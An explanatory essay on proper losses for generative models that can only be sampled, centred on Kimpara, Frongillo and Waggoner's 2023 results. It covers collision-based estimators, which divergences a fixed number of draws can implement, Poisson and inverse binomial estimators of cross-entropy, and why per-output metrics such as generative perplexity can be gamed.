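# Proper losses for generative models that can only be sampled: the result of Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner

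## The problem: scoring a model from its outputs alone

A generative model is a program that produces random outputs, such as sentences, pictures of faces, or possible weather for next week. Each possible output has some probability under the model, and the builder usually wants these probabilities to match a target, such as the distribution of sentences in Wikipedia. A score measures how close the match is. The standard scores are calculated from the model's probabilities, but for many models we can't determine these probabilities and can only run the model and look at its outputs.

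In *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner (2023) asked whether a sound score is possible under that restriction. They wanted a loss (a score where lower is better) that needs only independent draws from the model and the target, and whose average is lowest when the two have the same probabilities. All three worked at the University of Colorado Boulder, and they presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023. The paper covers evaluating models, not training them, and deals with discrete outputs, mostly from a finite set. An earlier preprint with the same title, Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), has no experiments and numbers some of the corollaries differently.

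### Proper losses

Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is q = 0.1, and a model gives heads probability p. We toss the coin and score the model with a loss that depends on p and the result. The expected loss is the average loss over many tosses.

The linear loss, which is minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome, can favour a wrong model over the correct one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and the model gives heads probability p. The loss is −p for heads and −(1 − p) for tails, so the expected loss is −0.9 + 0.8p, which is lowest at p = 0. A model on which the coin never lands heads gets −0.9, while the model with the right probabilities gets −0.82. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019) use this loss as a cautionary example in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, because minimising it leads to the wrong distribution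 even when one knows the target completely.

A loss is proper if no model has a lower expected loss than the model equal to the target, whatever the target is. It is strictly proper if every other model has a higher expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and to John McCarthy, who first stated the condition clearly in 1956.

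The two most common proper losses are the log loss and the squared loss. The log loss is −ln p(y), where y is the output that occurred and p(y) is the model's probability for it. Its expected value is the cross-entropy, −Σₓ q(x) ln p(x), which developers usually train language models to minimize. For the coin, the expected log loss is 0.325 at p = 0.1, compared with 0.346 at p = 0.05 and 0.362 at p = 0.2.

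The squared loss compares the model's probabilities with a list that has 1 for the output that occurred and 0 everywhere else, and adds up the squared differences. For the coin, the loss is 2(1 − p)² after heads and 2p² after tails. Its average is 2(p − 0.1)² + 0.18, which is again smallest at p = 0.1. The 0.18 doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't affect which model has the lowest average loss.

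A proper loss gives the true distribution the best expected score, but proper losses can rank wrong models differently. If a coin's true probability of heads is 0.1, the squared loss ranks a model with p = 0.01 above one with p = 0.2. The log loss ranks them the other way, because it penalizes a near-zero probability much more heavily when heads comes up. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these differences persist even with unlimited data, so someone still has to choose a loss that suits the application.

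Both losses depend on the model's probabilities. The log loss uses only the probability of the output that occurred, and Haghtalab and colleagues note that it is the only strictly proper loss (up to scaling) for which this is enough. The squared loss also uses the sum of the squares of all the model's probabilities, which is impractical to compute directly when the possible outputs are all English sentences up to a certain length.

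### Models whose probabilities nobody can read

In 2023 the standard example of a model that can only be sampled was the generative adversarial network, which turns random noise into images without computing a probability for any of them. Language models used to be easy to score, because a model that writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time has an explicit probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of the text.

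Some newer language models don't compute the probabilities of their outputs. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, compress several tokens into one vector of real numbers and train a model, CALM, to generate the next vector. The model has no finite vocabulary of vectors to assign probabilities to, so they can't train it on cross-entropy or report perplexity, the usual test score derived from cross-entropy.

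Diffusion language models, which turn noise into text over many steps, often provide only a bound on the log loss. For continuous diffusion models, *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (2026) reports upper bounds, whereas token-by-token models have exact values. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a bound of this kind with larger models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, to rank candidate answers in diffusion mode, evaluating it at 128 points along the noising process. A bound is still useful, but when two models are compared by their bounds, the result depends on how tight each bound is as well as how good each model is.

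Other models compute probabilities, but their owners withhold them. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) write in *Pinocchio* that many commercial services, including GPT, do not return log-probabilities, and that this is increasingly common among recent models. Wang and Zhang (2026) likewise write in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models can be reached only through interfaces that withhold these numbers. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

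Some services do return token probabilities. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses log-probabilities obtained directly from OpenAI's models and, for Google's Gemini, through the Vertex AI service, because Gemini's own interface did not offer them. When a service returns these probabilities, the log loss can be computed and there is little reason to use anything more elaborate. Reasoning models complicate this because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain that could have led to it, so the probabilities along one chain are not enough to calculate it.

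### What a loss may use, and what it should equal

Kimpara and colleagues distinguish two settings by how much access the evaluator has to the target distribution. In the "report-black-box" setting, the evaluator knows the target's probabilities in full but can only sample the model. An example is testing a die for fairness, where the target probability of each face is one sixth. In the "black-box" setting, the evaluator can only sample both. This is usual for generative models, and there may be very few samples from the target. A weather forecaster, for example, can run the model many times for a given day but observes that day's weather only once.

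In either setting, the loss can be computed from the number of times each output came up, because the order of independent draws carries no information about the probabilities.

A proper divergence is a function of p and q that, for each fixed q, is lowest at p = q. One could compute it directly if both distributions were fully known. The squared distance, the sum over outputs of (p(x) − q(x))², is one example. Cross-entropy is another, since the lowest value does not have to be zero. A loss computed from draws implements a divergence if its expected value equals that divergence for every p and every q. The loss is proper, in the report-black-box or black-box sense, if the divergence it implements is proper.

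The equality has to be exact for the number of draws taken. Statisticians often ask only that an estimate approach the right value as the sample grows. Many papers estimate divergences from samples in this looser sense, but Kimpara and colleagues remark that these estimators generally do not yield proper losses.

### The obvious score fails

Suppose we know the target and have n draws from the model. Let f(x) be the fraction of those draws that equal x. The obvious approach is to use f(x) in place of the model's probability of x.

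With the log loss this breaks down at once. Any output that occurs under the target but happens to be missing from the draws has frequency zero, and the loss is infinite. The squared distance always gives a finite number:

sum over x of (f(x) − q(x))²

Claim 1 of the paper is that this loss is not proper for any n. The reason is a short calculation. On average f(x) equals p(x), but it scatters around p(x) with variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/n. So split the gap f(x) − q(x) into the scatter, f(x) − p(x), and the true gap, p(x) − q(x). Squaring gives the square of each part plus a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the scatter does. What remains is

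average of (f(x) − q(x))² = (p(x) − q(x))² + p(x)(1 − p(x))/n

Summed over all outputs, the first part is the intended squared distance, and the second is a surplus of (1 − Σp(x)²)/n. The surplus is zero for a model that always produces the same output and largest for a model that spreads its probability evenly. Up to a point, making a model less varied than the target therefore lowers the surplus by more than it raises the squared distance.

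For the coin, heads and tails contribute equally and the expected loss is

2(p − q)² + 2p(1 − p)/n

Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at p = (2nq − 1)/(2(n − 1)), or at p = 0 if that is negative. With q = 0.1 the numbers are these:

| Draws from the model (n) | p with the lowest expected loss | Expected loss at that p | Expected loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0360 |
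| 10 | 0.056 | 0.0144 | 0.0180 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 0.00177 | 0.00180 |

Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 1 in 10. With ten draws, a model with little more than half that chance of heads has an expected loss a fifth lower than the correct model's. With five draws or fewer, the best-scoring model never produces heads. In general, the best-scoring model never produces an event of probability q when the number of draws n is at most 1/(2q), so it omits a one-in-a-thousand event at anything up to 500 draws.

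Repeating the test does not help, because averaging removes only the noise around the expected score, and the expected score is itself better for the wrong coin. Someone who averages each coin's scores over a million separate batches of ten draws will get almost exactly 0.0144 and 0.0180, and will be more confident in the wrong coin.

With more than two outputs and at least two draws, the model that does best under the uncorrected score can be found by subtracting the same amount from each of the target's probabilities, stopping at zero, until 1/n of the total is gone, and then scaling up the rest to sum to one. Any output whose probability is less than the amount subtracted gets probability zero. For the coin at n = 10, the subtraction takes (0.1, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.85), and the scaling gives (0.056, 0.944), as in the table.

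With n draws, the total probability lost is at most 1/n, so with thousands of draws the preferred model is close to the target, and someone who can sample quickly might reasonably ignore the error. But small samples are common, because each draw requires running at least part of the model. Shao and colleagues, who train CALM with a different loss that also works from draws, take eight from the model at each step to limit computation. Plugging eight observed frequencies into the squared distance could remove up to an eighth of the target's probability.

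### When the same surplus does no harm

If we also have to sample the target, with m draws, and use observed frequencies for both p and q, the same calculation gives a second surplus of (1 − Σq(x)²)/m. This surplus depends only on the target, so it shifts every model's score by the same amount, like the 0.18 in the coin's squared loss. It doesn't change how the models rank, whereas the first surplus can, because it varies with p.

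Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran into the harmless kind. They compared methods for predicting how likely a language model is to answer a given question correctly. A method outputs a confidence s, and its score is the squared gap between s and the model's true success rate μ on that question, averaged over questions. Nobody knows μ exactly, so they sampled 100 answers per question and used the fraction that were correct. The expected score for a question is then

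(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/100

which has the same shape as the coin's expected loss. But the surplus contains μ and not s. The noise is in the labels against which they score the methods, and the methods all face the same labels. Yang and colleagues show how to subtract an estimate of the surplus, and note that doing so changes the scores and leaves the ranking of methods where it was. The surplus is also small here, at most 0.0025 per question.

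Their statement applies to methods compared on one language model and one dataset, and would not apply to a comparison between language models. Each language model has its own μ for every question, and so its own surplus. The surplus is smaller for a model whose answers are consistently right or consistently wrong than for one whose answers to the same question are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The same problem always arises in scoring a generative model, because the draws that produce the noise come from the model being scored. The surplus therefore has to be removed from the score, which Kimpara and colleagues do by estimating the variance from the same draws and subtracting the estimate.

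## Building a proper loss from a fixed number of draws

To build a proper loss, we first choose a proper divergence for the loss to equal on average. We then try to write the divergence as a polynomial in the model's probabilities, which is a finite sum of products of those probabilities. If this works, we replace each product with an unbiased estimator, a quantity that is computed from the draws and equals the product on average. The product with the most factors determines how many draws the loss needs.

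For the squared distance, each output contributes

(p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q²

When the evaluator knows q, only p and p² need estimating. The observed frequency of an output is an unbiased estimator of p, but its square overestimates p² on average. This excess made the uncorrected loss favour the wrong coin.

### Counting pairs of draws

Let H be the number of the n model draws that equal x. The squared frequency, H²/n², is the share of ordered pairs of draws in which both are x, when each draw is also paired with itself. These self-pairs cause the trouble, because a draw paired with itself is x twice with probability p instead of p². Without them there are n(n − 1) pairs, and x fills both places in H(H − 1) of them. The estimator is

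H(H − 1)/(n(n − 1))

Two different draws are independent, so both are x with probability p². The share of pairs in which both draws are x therefore has an expected value of exactly p². Summing this share over all outputs gives the share of pairs that collide, meaning both draws gave the same output.

In Claim 2, Kimpara and colleagues subtract a variance estimate of f(1 − f)/(n − 1) for each frequency f. Removing the self-pairs gives the same corrected loss. If the target is a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads, ten tosses with no heads get a corrected loss of 0.02, and ten tosses with one head get −0.02. A coin that never lands heads therefore always gets 0.02, its true squared distance from the target, while a coin that matches the target averages 0.

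Higher powers work in the same way. To estimate p³, count the ordered triples of different draws in which all three are x, which gives H(H − 1)(H − 2)/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)). To estimate a product such as p(A)²p(B), count the triples with A in the first two places and B in the third:

H(A)(H(A) − 1)H(B)/(n(n − 1)(n − 2))

In general, each output that appears j times in the product contributes the falling factorial H(H − 1)…(H − j + 1) to the numerator. The denominator is a falling factorial of n with as many factors as the whole product. This estimator has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators of the product.

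### The squared distance from four draws

If the evaluator can only sample the target, q² needs the same treatment as p². Let K be the number of the m target draws that equal x. The loss in Claim 3 is the sum over all outputs of

H(H − 1)/(n(n − 1)) − 2HK/(nm) + K(K − 1)/(m(m − 1))

The loss is the share of pairs of model draws that match, plus the share of pairs of target draws that match, minus twice the share of matches between a model draw and a target draw. Its expected value is the squared distance between the two distributions whenever n and m are both at least two. Outputs that appear in neither sample contribute zero, so the sum has at most n + m nonzero terms, however many outputs are possible.

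Suppose a model always says A, the target is a fair coin with sides A and B, and we take two draws from each. The model's draws always collide, so the loss depends only on the target's draws:

| Target draws | Probability | Model pairs that collide | Target pairs that collide | Share of matches across | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One A, one B | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
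| B and B | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The average is 0.5, and the true squared distance is (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.5.

A single loss value can be negative, even though a squared distance can't. If the model is also a fair coin and both sides draw one A and one B, the two draws on each side differ, half of the cross pairs match, and the loss is −1. The correct model's losses average zero, so some must be negative unless they are all zero.

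Rounding the negative values up to zero would make the loss improper. With two draws from each side and a target that lands heads with probability 0.1, rounding changes the expected loss from 2(p − 0.1)² to 2(p − 0.1)² + 0.36p(1 − p). The minimum moves from p = 0.1 to about p = 0.012, so the loss is again lowest for a coin that almost never lands heads.

Kimpara and colleagues call it "somewhat remarkable" that four draws are enough to give the right loss on average, even when the possible outputs are all sentences up to some length. A single value from four draws is still very noisy.

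### Which divergences a fixed number of draws can implement

When the evaluator knows the target, a loss computed from n model draws can implement a proper divergence if and only if the divergence is a polynomial of degree at most n in the model's probabilities (Theorem 1). The degree is the largest number of probabilities multiplied together in any term, counting repeats. When the evaluator instead has n draws from the model and m from the target, the divergence must also be a polynomial of degree at most m in the target's probabilities (Theorem 2).

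The estimators above show that every such polynomial is within reach. To see that nothing else is, take any loss computed from n draws. It assigns a number to each possible sequence of outputs x₁, …, xₙ, and the model produces that sequence with probability p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(xₙ). The expected loss is therefore

sum over sequences of L(x₁, …, xₙ) p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(xₙ)

With finitely many possible outputs, the expected loss is a finite sum of products of n of the model's probabilities, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n, whatever numbers the loss assigns. For a coin tossed twice, the expected loss as a function of p, the probability of heads, is a parabola or a straight line. If the evaluator also draws m samples from the target, each product includes m of the target's probabilities too, and the rest of the argument is the same.

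According to the paper's abstract, the number of draws must "exceed" the degree, but the theorems only require it to be at least the degree. Because probabilities sum to 1, the same function can be written as polynomials of different degrees, and the degree that counts is the lowest of these. For a coin, p(heads)² + p(heads)p(tails) looks like degree two, but it equals p(heads), which one draw can estimate.

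The sum of (p − q)ᵏ is a proper divergence for every even k. By Corollary 2, it needs exactly k model draws when the target is known, and k draws from each of the model and the target when the target must be sampled too. With k = 4, an output whose probability is off by 0.2 counts sixteen times as much as one that is off by 0.1, compared with four times for the squared distance. A larger k therefore requires more draws but gives more weight to the worst-matched outputs. The sum of the absolute gaps |p − q| is also a proper divergence, but no fixed number of draws can implement it, because its graph has a corner at p = q and no polynomial has a corner.

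Cross-entropy, −Σq ln p, isn't a polynomial either (Corollary 3), so it can't be the expected value of a loss computed from a fixed number of draws. A direct argument also shows this. With a fixed number of draws and finitely many outputs, there are only finitely many possible sequences, so the expected loss can't exceed the largest loss assigned to any of them. Cross-entropy, however, can grow without limit. If heads has probability 0.1 under the target, cross-entropy rises by about 0.23 each time the model's probability of heads falls by a factor of ten. Making the loss infinite for some sequence doesn't help, because any model that gives every output some probability will sometimes produce that sequence, so its expected loss would be infinite too.

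### The Brier loss from three draws

The second target draw in Claim 3 is needed only to estimate Σq², which is the same for every model. Dropping that term leaves the Brier loss, whose expected value is Σ(p² − 2pq). Two model draws and one target draw are enough to compute a loss with this expected value. The loss is 1 if the two model draws are equal and 0 otherwise, minus 1 for each model draw that equals the target draw. The two model draws are equal with probability Σp², and each equals the target draw with probability Σpq, which gives the expected value above.

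For the fair-coin target, a model that always says A has a loss of −1 when the target draw is A and 1 when it is B, which averages 0. A fair-coin model averages −0.5, because its draws match each other half the time and each matches the target draw half the time. The difference of 0.5 is again the squared distance. A perfect model's average loss is −Σq², which can't be estimated from one target draw, so the Brier loss can show which of two models is closer to the target but not how close either one is.

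Shao and colleagues test CALM using the same three comparisons with the signs reversed. They explain that without the collision term, the rest is equivalent to the linear loss, which favours a model that always gives the most common output.

An appendix to Kimpara and colleagues' paper gives a way to find other losses that need only one target draw. Take a convex polynomial g of the probabilities and measure how far g(q) lies above the tangent to g at p. This gap is never negative because g is convex, and it is zero when p = q. For g = Σp², the gap is the squared distance. For g = Σp³, it is the sum of (p − q)²(q + 2p), which gives more weight to errors on common outputs. After dropping Σq³, the rest can be estimated from three model draws and one target draw. The loss is 2 if all three model draws agree and 0 otherwise, minus 1 for each pair of model draws that both equal the target draw.

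### One model draw is never enough

A loss computed from a single model draw can't be strictly proper, however many target draws it uses (Corollary 8). For a given target, let c(x) be the average loss when the model outputs x, and let p(x) be the probability that it does. The model's expected loss is Σp(x)c(x), a weighted average that can't be lower than the smallest c(x). A model that always outputs the x with the smallest c(x) therefore does at least as well as the true distribution. If the target gives every output some probability, the loss can be proper only when all the c(x) are equal, and then every model has the same expected loss.

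Many common measures have this form, because they rate each output separately and average the ratings. Rating more outputs doesn't change the expected score. A strictly proper loss has to compare the model's outputs with each other.

One such measure is the average score from a judge, which may be a person or another language model. Another is generative perplexity, the perplexity of the generated text under a separate language model, which is low when that model gives the text a high probability. Researchers often use it for diffusion language models. For texts of equal length, it increases with an average of scores given to each text separately. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that a generator minimizes it by always producing the scoring model's most likely text. Even a generator that reproduces the scoring model's distribution exactly has a higher generative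 perplexity.

To see how badly this can fail in practice, they built generators that need no training. One repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text in order of frequency, producing the same meaningless text every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real text.

Researchers had already noticed that repetitive text can score well. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes how they responded by also reporting unigram entropy, which measures how varied the words are within each text. But unigram entropy also scores one text at a time, and the 400-token generator scored higher on it than real text did.

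Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, got the same result with fluent text. They picked one passage with low perplexity and varied words from 512 real passages, and replaced all 512 with copies of it. Generative perplexity fell from 15.14 to 6.43 and entropy rose from 5.44 to 5.74, so both scores improved even though every text was now the same.

Aiming for the scores of real text instead of the best possible scores wouldn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues prove that for any distribution over a finite collection of equally long texts, some distribution over at most three of those texts has exactly the same perplexity and entropy. If each text is a point on a plane with its two scores as coordinates, the average under the original distribution lies in a triangle with texts at its corners, so some weighting of those three texts gives the same average.

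Language models used as judges are less likely to give nonsense a high score. In Franca and Tong's tests, three of four such judges ranked every untrained generator below every trained one. But a judge's score for one good text can't show whether the generator produces little else. The outputs of a model called CoBit-M, for example, overlapped heavily with one another. The judge that agreed best with human raters ranked it third of twelve trained generators, but it came last on average over six measures that compare whole collections of text. A mean judge score can't establish that a model has the right distribution, though it is useful to someone who only wants good outputs.

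### What was known before

Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1950 that a function of the probabilities has an unbiased estimator from n draws exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most n. Theorem 1 applies this result to proper divergences, and Theorem 2 applies it to the model and the target separately.

Proper losses computed from draws existed too. The energy distance, which applies to numbers and vectors, is twice the average distance between a model draw and a target draw, minus the average distance between two model draws, minus the average distance between two target draws. Two draws each from the model and the target are enough to estimate it without bias. Kimpara and colleagues call it a "pre-existing proof of concept" for their ideas. If the distance between two outputs is 0 when they are identical and 1 otherwise, the energy distance becomes the squared distance, and its estimator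 becomes the loss in Claim 3.

Kernel distances generalise this by using a chosen measure of similarity between outputs, called a kernel. When the kernel is fixed in advance, the distance has an explicit formula. Kimpara and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this case when they say that kernel distances are typically available only in "variational form", as a maximum over many functions, and so aren't proper in practice. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased estimator for the scores based on these distances, which needs several model draws and one observation. If the distance between two outputs is 0 when they are identical and 1 otherwise, the score is half the Brier loss plus a constant.

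Jiang and colleagues use a kernel distance to compare generated text with real text. They leave out self-pairs and keep negative values, as in Claim 3, but texts can count as similar without being identical, which matters when exact collisions between long texts are rare. They measure similarity between representations taken from the internal states of GPT-2-large, an older language model. The score therefore can't detect differences that the representation leaves out. If the representation covers only the beginning of each text, for example, a model can get a perfect average score while everything after that point is wrong.

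Estimators for the squared loss and the Brier loss already existed. Kimpara and colleagues added a general test that covers every proper divergence on a finite set of outputs. It determines whether a fixed number of draws can implement the divergence and, if so, exactly how many are needed. They also showed that cross-entropy can be implemented if the number of draws is random.

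## Cross-entropy with a random number of draws

With a fixed number of draws n, the expected loss is a polynomial of degree at most n, so it can't equal cross-entropy. If the number of draws is random and has no upper limit, the expected loss is an average over every possible number of draws, and larger numbers contribute higher powers. The result can be an infinite power series, and the logarithm has one. For any p above zero,

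−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The power (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k draws from the model all miss an output of probability p, so we can estimate it from draws.

With n draws we can estimate the first n terms without bias, but not the rest. For an output with p = 0.1, the first ten terms add up to 2.12 out of 2.30. For p = 0.001 they add up to only 2.92 out of 6.91, so more is missing for rarer outputs. *Bring the noise* (2025), a paper on particle-collider simulations, uses the same argument to show that a fixed number of simulated events can't give an unbiased estimate of a likelihood that contains every power of an unknown probability. The coefficients of the series in that problem shrink factorially, so the bias also shrinks factorially as the number of events grows, whereas the coefficients of the logarithm shrink only as 1/k.

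### Poisson sampling

Kimpara and colleagues use a Poisson-distributed number of draws. The evaluator chooses a mean a, picks a random number N that equals j with probability aʲe⁻ᵃ/j!, and draws N outputs from the model.

Drawing a Poisson number of samples makes the counts of different outputs independent. If we toss a coin exactly ten times and get three heads, we must have seven tails, but if the number of tosses is Poisson, knowing the number of heads doesn't help us predict the number of tails. The count of each output x follows its own Poisson distribution, with mean a·p(x).

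Poisson counts also allow unbiased estimates of every power. If T has a Poisson distribution with mean t, the average of T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1) is exactly tᵏ. To check this, multiply the falling factorial of each possible value j by the probability of j:

j!/(j − k)! × tʲe⁻ᵗ/j! = tᵏ × tʲ⁻ᵏe⁻ᵗ/(j − k)!

The factor after tᵏ is the Poisson probability of j − k, and these probabilities sum to one. Dividing the falling factorial of an output's count by aᵏ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of p(x)ᵏ.

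This works for any k. When k is far above the usual number of draws, the estimate is zero in most batches and very large in a few. With a = 1, for example, the estimate of a fifth power is zero unless the output comes up at least five times, in which case it is at least 120.

By Corollary 10, Poisson sampling can implement a proper divergence if and only if the divergence has a power series in the probabilities of the model and the target, with non-negative integer powers and finite coefficients, and is infinite wherever the series is. This includes every proper divergence that a fixed number of draws can implement, because those are polynomials, which are finite power series.

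### The loss in Lemma 1

Suppose y is a draw from the target, and let R be the number of misses, meaning model draws that differ from y. The loss for y is

sum over k from 1 to R of R(R − 1)…(R − k + 1)/(k aᵏ)

R has a Poisson distribution with mean a(1 − p(y)), so the kth term averages (1 − p(y))ᵏ/k. No term is negative, so the average of the sum is the sum of these averages, which is −ln p(y). Averaging this over target draws gives the cross-entropy.

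In Lemma 1 the number of target draws is also Poisson, with mean b, and the evaluator adds up the losses and divides by b. But cross-entropy has degree one in the target's probabilities, so any fixed number of target draws also works, even one. If the target can produce an output that the model can't, the cross-entropy is infinite, and so is the expected loss, although the loss is finite for every batch.

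The loss is quick to compute. With many target draws, the evaluator computes one sum of at most N terms for each distinct number of misses. Outputs with different numbers of misses also have different numbers of hits. The hits for all outputs add up to at most N, so there are at most about √(2N) distinct hit counts above zero. The running time in Corollary 11 therefore grows with the number of possible outputs plus N^1.5. If the evaluator stores counts only for outputs that appeared, the mean number of target draws can replace the number of possible outputs in this bound.

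The method also extends to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σq ln(q/p), which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q. (The paper says "plus", which is a sign error.) Subtracting the entropy doesn't change how models rank, but it gives a perfect model an expected score of zero. To estimate the entropy, we use the target in place of the model and score each target draw against the target draws that differ from it. This requires a Poisson number of target draws, so a single observation isn't enough.

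### Why the Poisson loss usually comes out too low

Suppose the target draw has probability 0.1 under the model, and the mean number of model draws is ten. The loss should average 2.303. The formula in Lemma 1 gives these values:

| Misses | Loss | Probability of exactly this many misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 6.1% |
| 10 | 1.91 | 11.9% |
| 15 | 6.77 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 62.4 | 0.06% |
| 30 | about 300,000 | 0.000002% |

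The median batch has nine misses and a loss of 1.55, and 71% of batches give a loss below the true value. Only about one batch in 950 has 20 or more misses, but these batches account for a tenth of the average loss.

Kimpara and colleagues left the variance of their losses to later work, but their formula implies that the variance of this one is infinite. With R misses, the last term of the loss is R!/(R aᴿ), and the whole loss is at least as large. The probability of R misses is e^(−a(1−p)) (a(1 − p))ᴿ/R!. Squaring the last term and multiplying by this probability gives

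e^(−a(1−p)) × (R!/R²) × ((1 − p)/a)ᴿ

As R grows, the factorial eventually outgrows any fixed number raised to the power R, so this product increases without limit. The average squared loss is therefore infinite for every mean a and every p below 1. When a is large and the output is common, the batches that make it infinite are so rare that nobody would ever see one. But with a = 10 and p = 0.1, the loss is already severely skewed.

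This may explain why the Poisson estimator "consistently under-estimates the true loss value", as the paper's section on experiments reports. An unbiased estimator's average over all possible batches equals the true loss, but 30 trials per setting will usually miss the rare batches whose high estimates bring the average up to that value.

Most of the noise comes from the random size of the batch. In the example, the number of misses has variance 9, and 8.1 of that comes from variation in N, which has nothing to do with the model. The loss doesn't depend on the number of hits, so ten misses give 1.91 whether there were also ten hits or none. When R is well below a, the loss is close to −ln(1 − R/a). The loss is accurate only if the noise in R/a, which is about 1/√a for a rare output, is small compared with p, so a has to be well above 1/p². One model in the experiments was uniform over 10,000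 outputs, so 1/p² was a hundred million, but the experiments used at most a million draws.

### Drawing until the model reproduces the observation

There is an older way to get the same expected value. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, wanted to fit simulations of human decisions to experimental data. Such a simulation can produce choices, but often nobody can calculate their probabilities. Their method, inverse binomial sampling, draws from the model until an output matches the observation. If the match comes at draw K, the loss is

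1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)

or zero if the first draw matches.

This score is unbiased because the term 1/k appears in the sum exactly when the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected loss is therefore the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k, which is −ln p. Van Opheusden and colleagues adapted this argument from a more general 1959 theorem by de Groot. They also show that no other score is unbiased under this stopping rule, because a function has only one set of power-series coefficients.

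Both methods estimate the same series term by term. To estimate (1 − p)ᵏ, the Poisson loss uses a falling factorial that can be very large, while inverse binomial sampling uses 1 if the first k draws all missed the observation and 0 otherwise. The variance of inverse binomial sampling is the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k², which is at most π²/6, or about 1.64. Its standard deviation for one observation is therefore at most about 1.28, however rare the observation is under the model.

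For p = 0.1, the method takes ten draws on average, as in the Poisson example. The true value is 2.303, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.14. A match at the fourth draw, for example, gives 1.833. A single score is therefore rough, but averaging repeated scores reduces the error as usual. The evaluator can also estimate the variance with the sum 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/(K − 1)², whose expected value equals the variance by the same argument as before.

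The drawback is the number of draws, which averages 1/p. Averaged over target draws, this is the sum of q(x)/p(x), which equals the number of possible outputs if the model is perfect. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, use this fact to estimate how many classes a population has by taking one draw and counting how many more draws it takes for the same class to come up again. They show that scoring this wait with the same harmonic sum gives an unbiased estimate of the entropy. Applying this method to the target estimates the target's entropy, which is subtracted from the cross-entropy to get the KL divergence.

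If the model can't produce the observation, the procedure never stops. The cross-entropy is infinite in that case, but an evaluation still has to finish. van Opheusden and colleagues suggest having the model produce a uniformly random output with a small probability, such as 0.01, or stopping once the estimate for the whole dataset passes a threshold. The random outputs change the model being scored, and they help little when there are many possible outputs, because one percent spread over a million outputs gives each one a chance of only 1 in 100 million.

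Limiting the number of draws per observation brings back the bias. If we stop after ten misses and score 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, the expected loss is the sum of only the first ten terms of the series. For a target coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, a coin that never lands heads has an expected loss of 0.293, which is lower than the correct coin's 0.307.

### Estimating the logarithm from a fixed number of draws

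A simpler workaround is to take n draws, count the hits, and use −ln((hits + 1)/(n + 1)). Adding one to each number avoids an infinite loss when there are no hits. But with no hits, the loss is ln(n + 1) whether the output has probability 0.01 or zero, so with ten draws the loss is at most 2.40. For p = 0.1, it averages 1.82 instead of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. With the same target coin and ten draws, a coin that never lands heads has an expected loss of 0.240, lower than the 0.272 for the correct coin.

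The bias is small once n is well above 1/p, and van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that fixed sampling is then slightly more efficient than the basic form of their method. But nobody knows p in advance, and an n large enough for the least likely observation wastes draws on all the others. More data don't help, because the total bias grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

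They tested fixed sampling and inverse binomial sampling on simulated data from an experiment in which a person judges 600 times whether a pattern tilts left or right. With fewer than 20 draws per judgment, fixed sampling gave a strongly biased estimate of how noisy the person's perception was. Inverse binomial sampling estimated it well with an average of 2.22 draws per judgment.

In weather forecasting, *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2015) reports a bias in the opposite direction. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson fitted a Normal distribution to a small set of forecasts, called an ensemble, and calculated the log loss of the fitted curve. With five forecasts drawn from the correct distribution, the average loss was more than 0.5 too high, and the ensemble with the best expected score was more spread out than the weather. They derived an exact correction for ensembles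 of four or more forecasts. The correction is compatible with the impossibility result because it assumes that the forecasts come from a Normal distribution, whereas a proper loss has to work for every distribution.

### Which method came first

In 2020, van Opheusden and colleagues pointed out that drawing an observation from one distribution and applying inverse binomial sampling to another gives an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy between them. In 2023, Kimpara and colleagues described their loss as "the first black-box proper loss that in expectation equals the cross entropy". Their paper cites neither van Opheusden and colleagues' work nor de Groot's.

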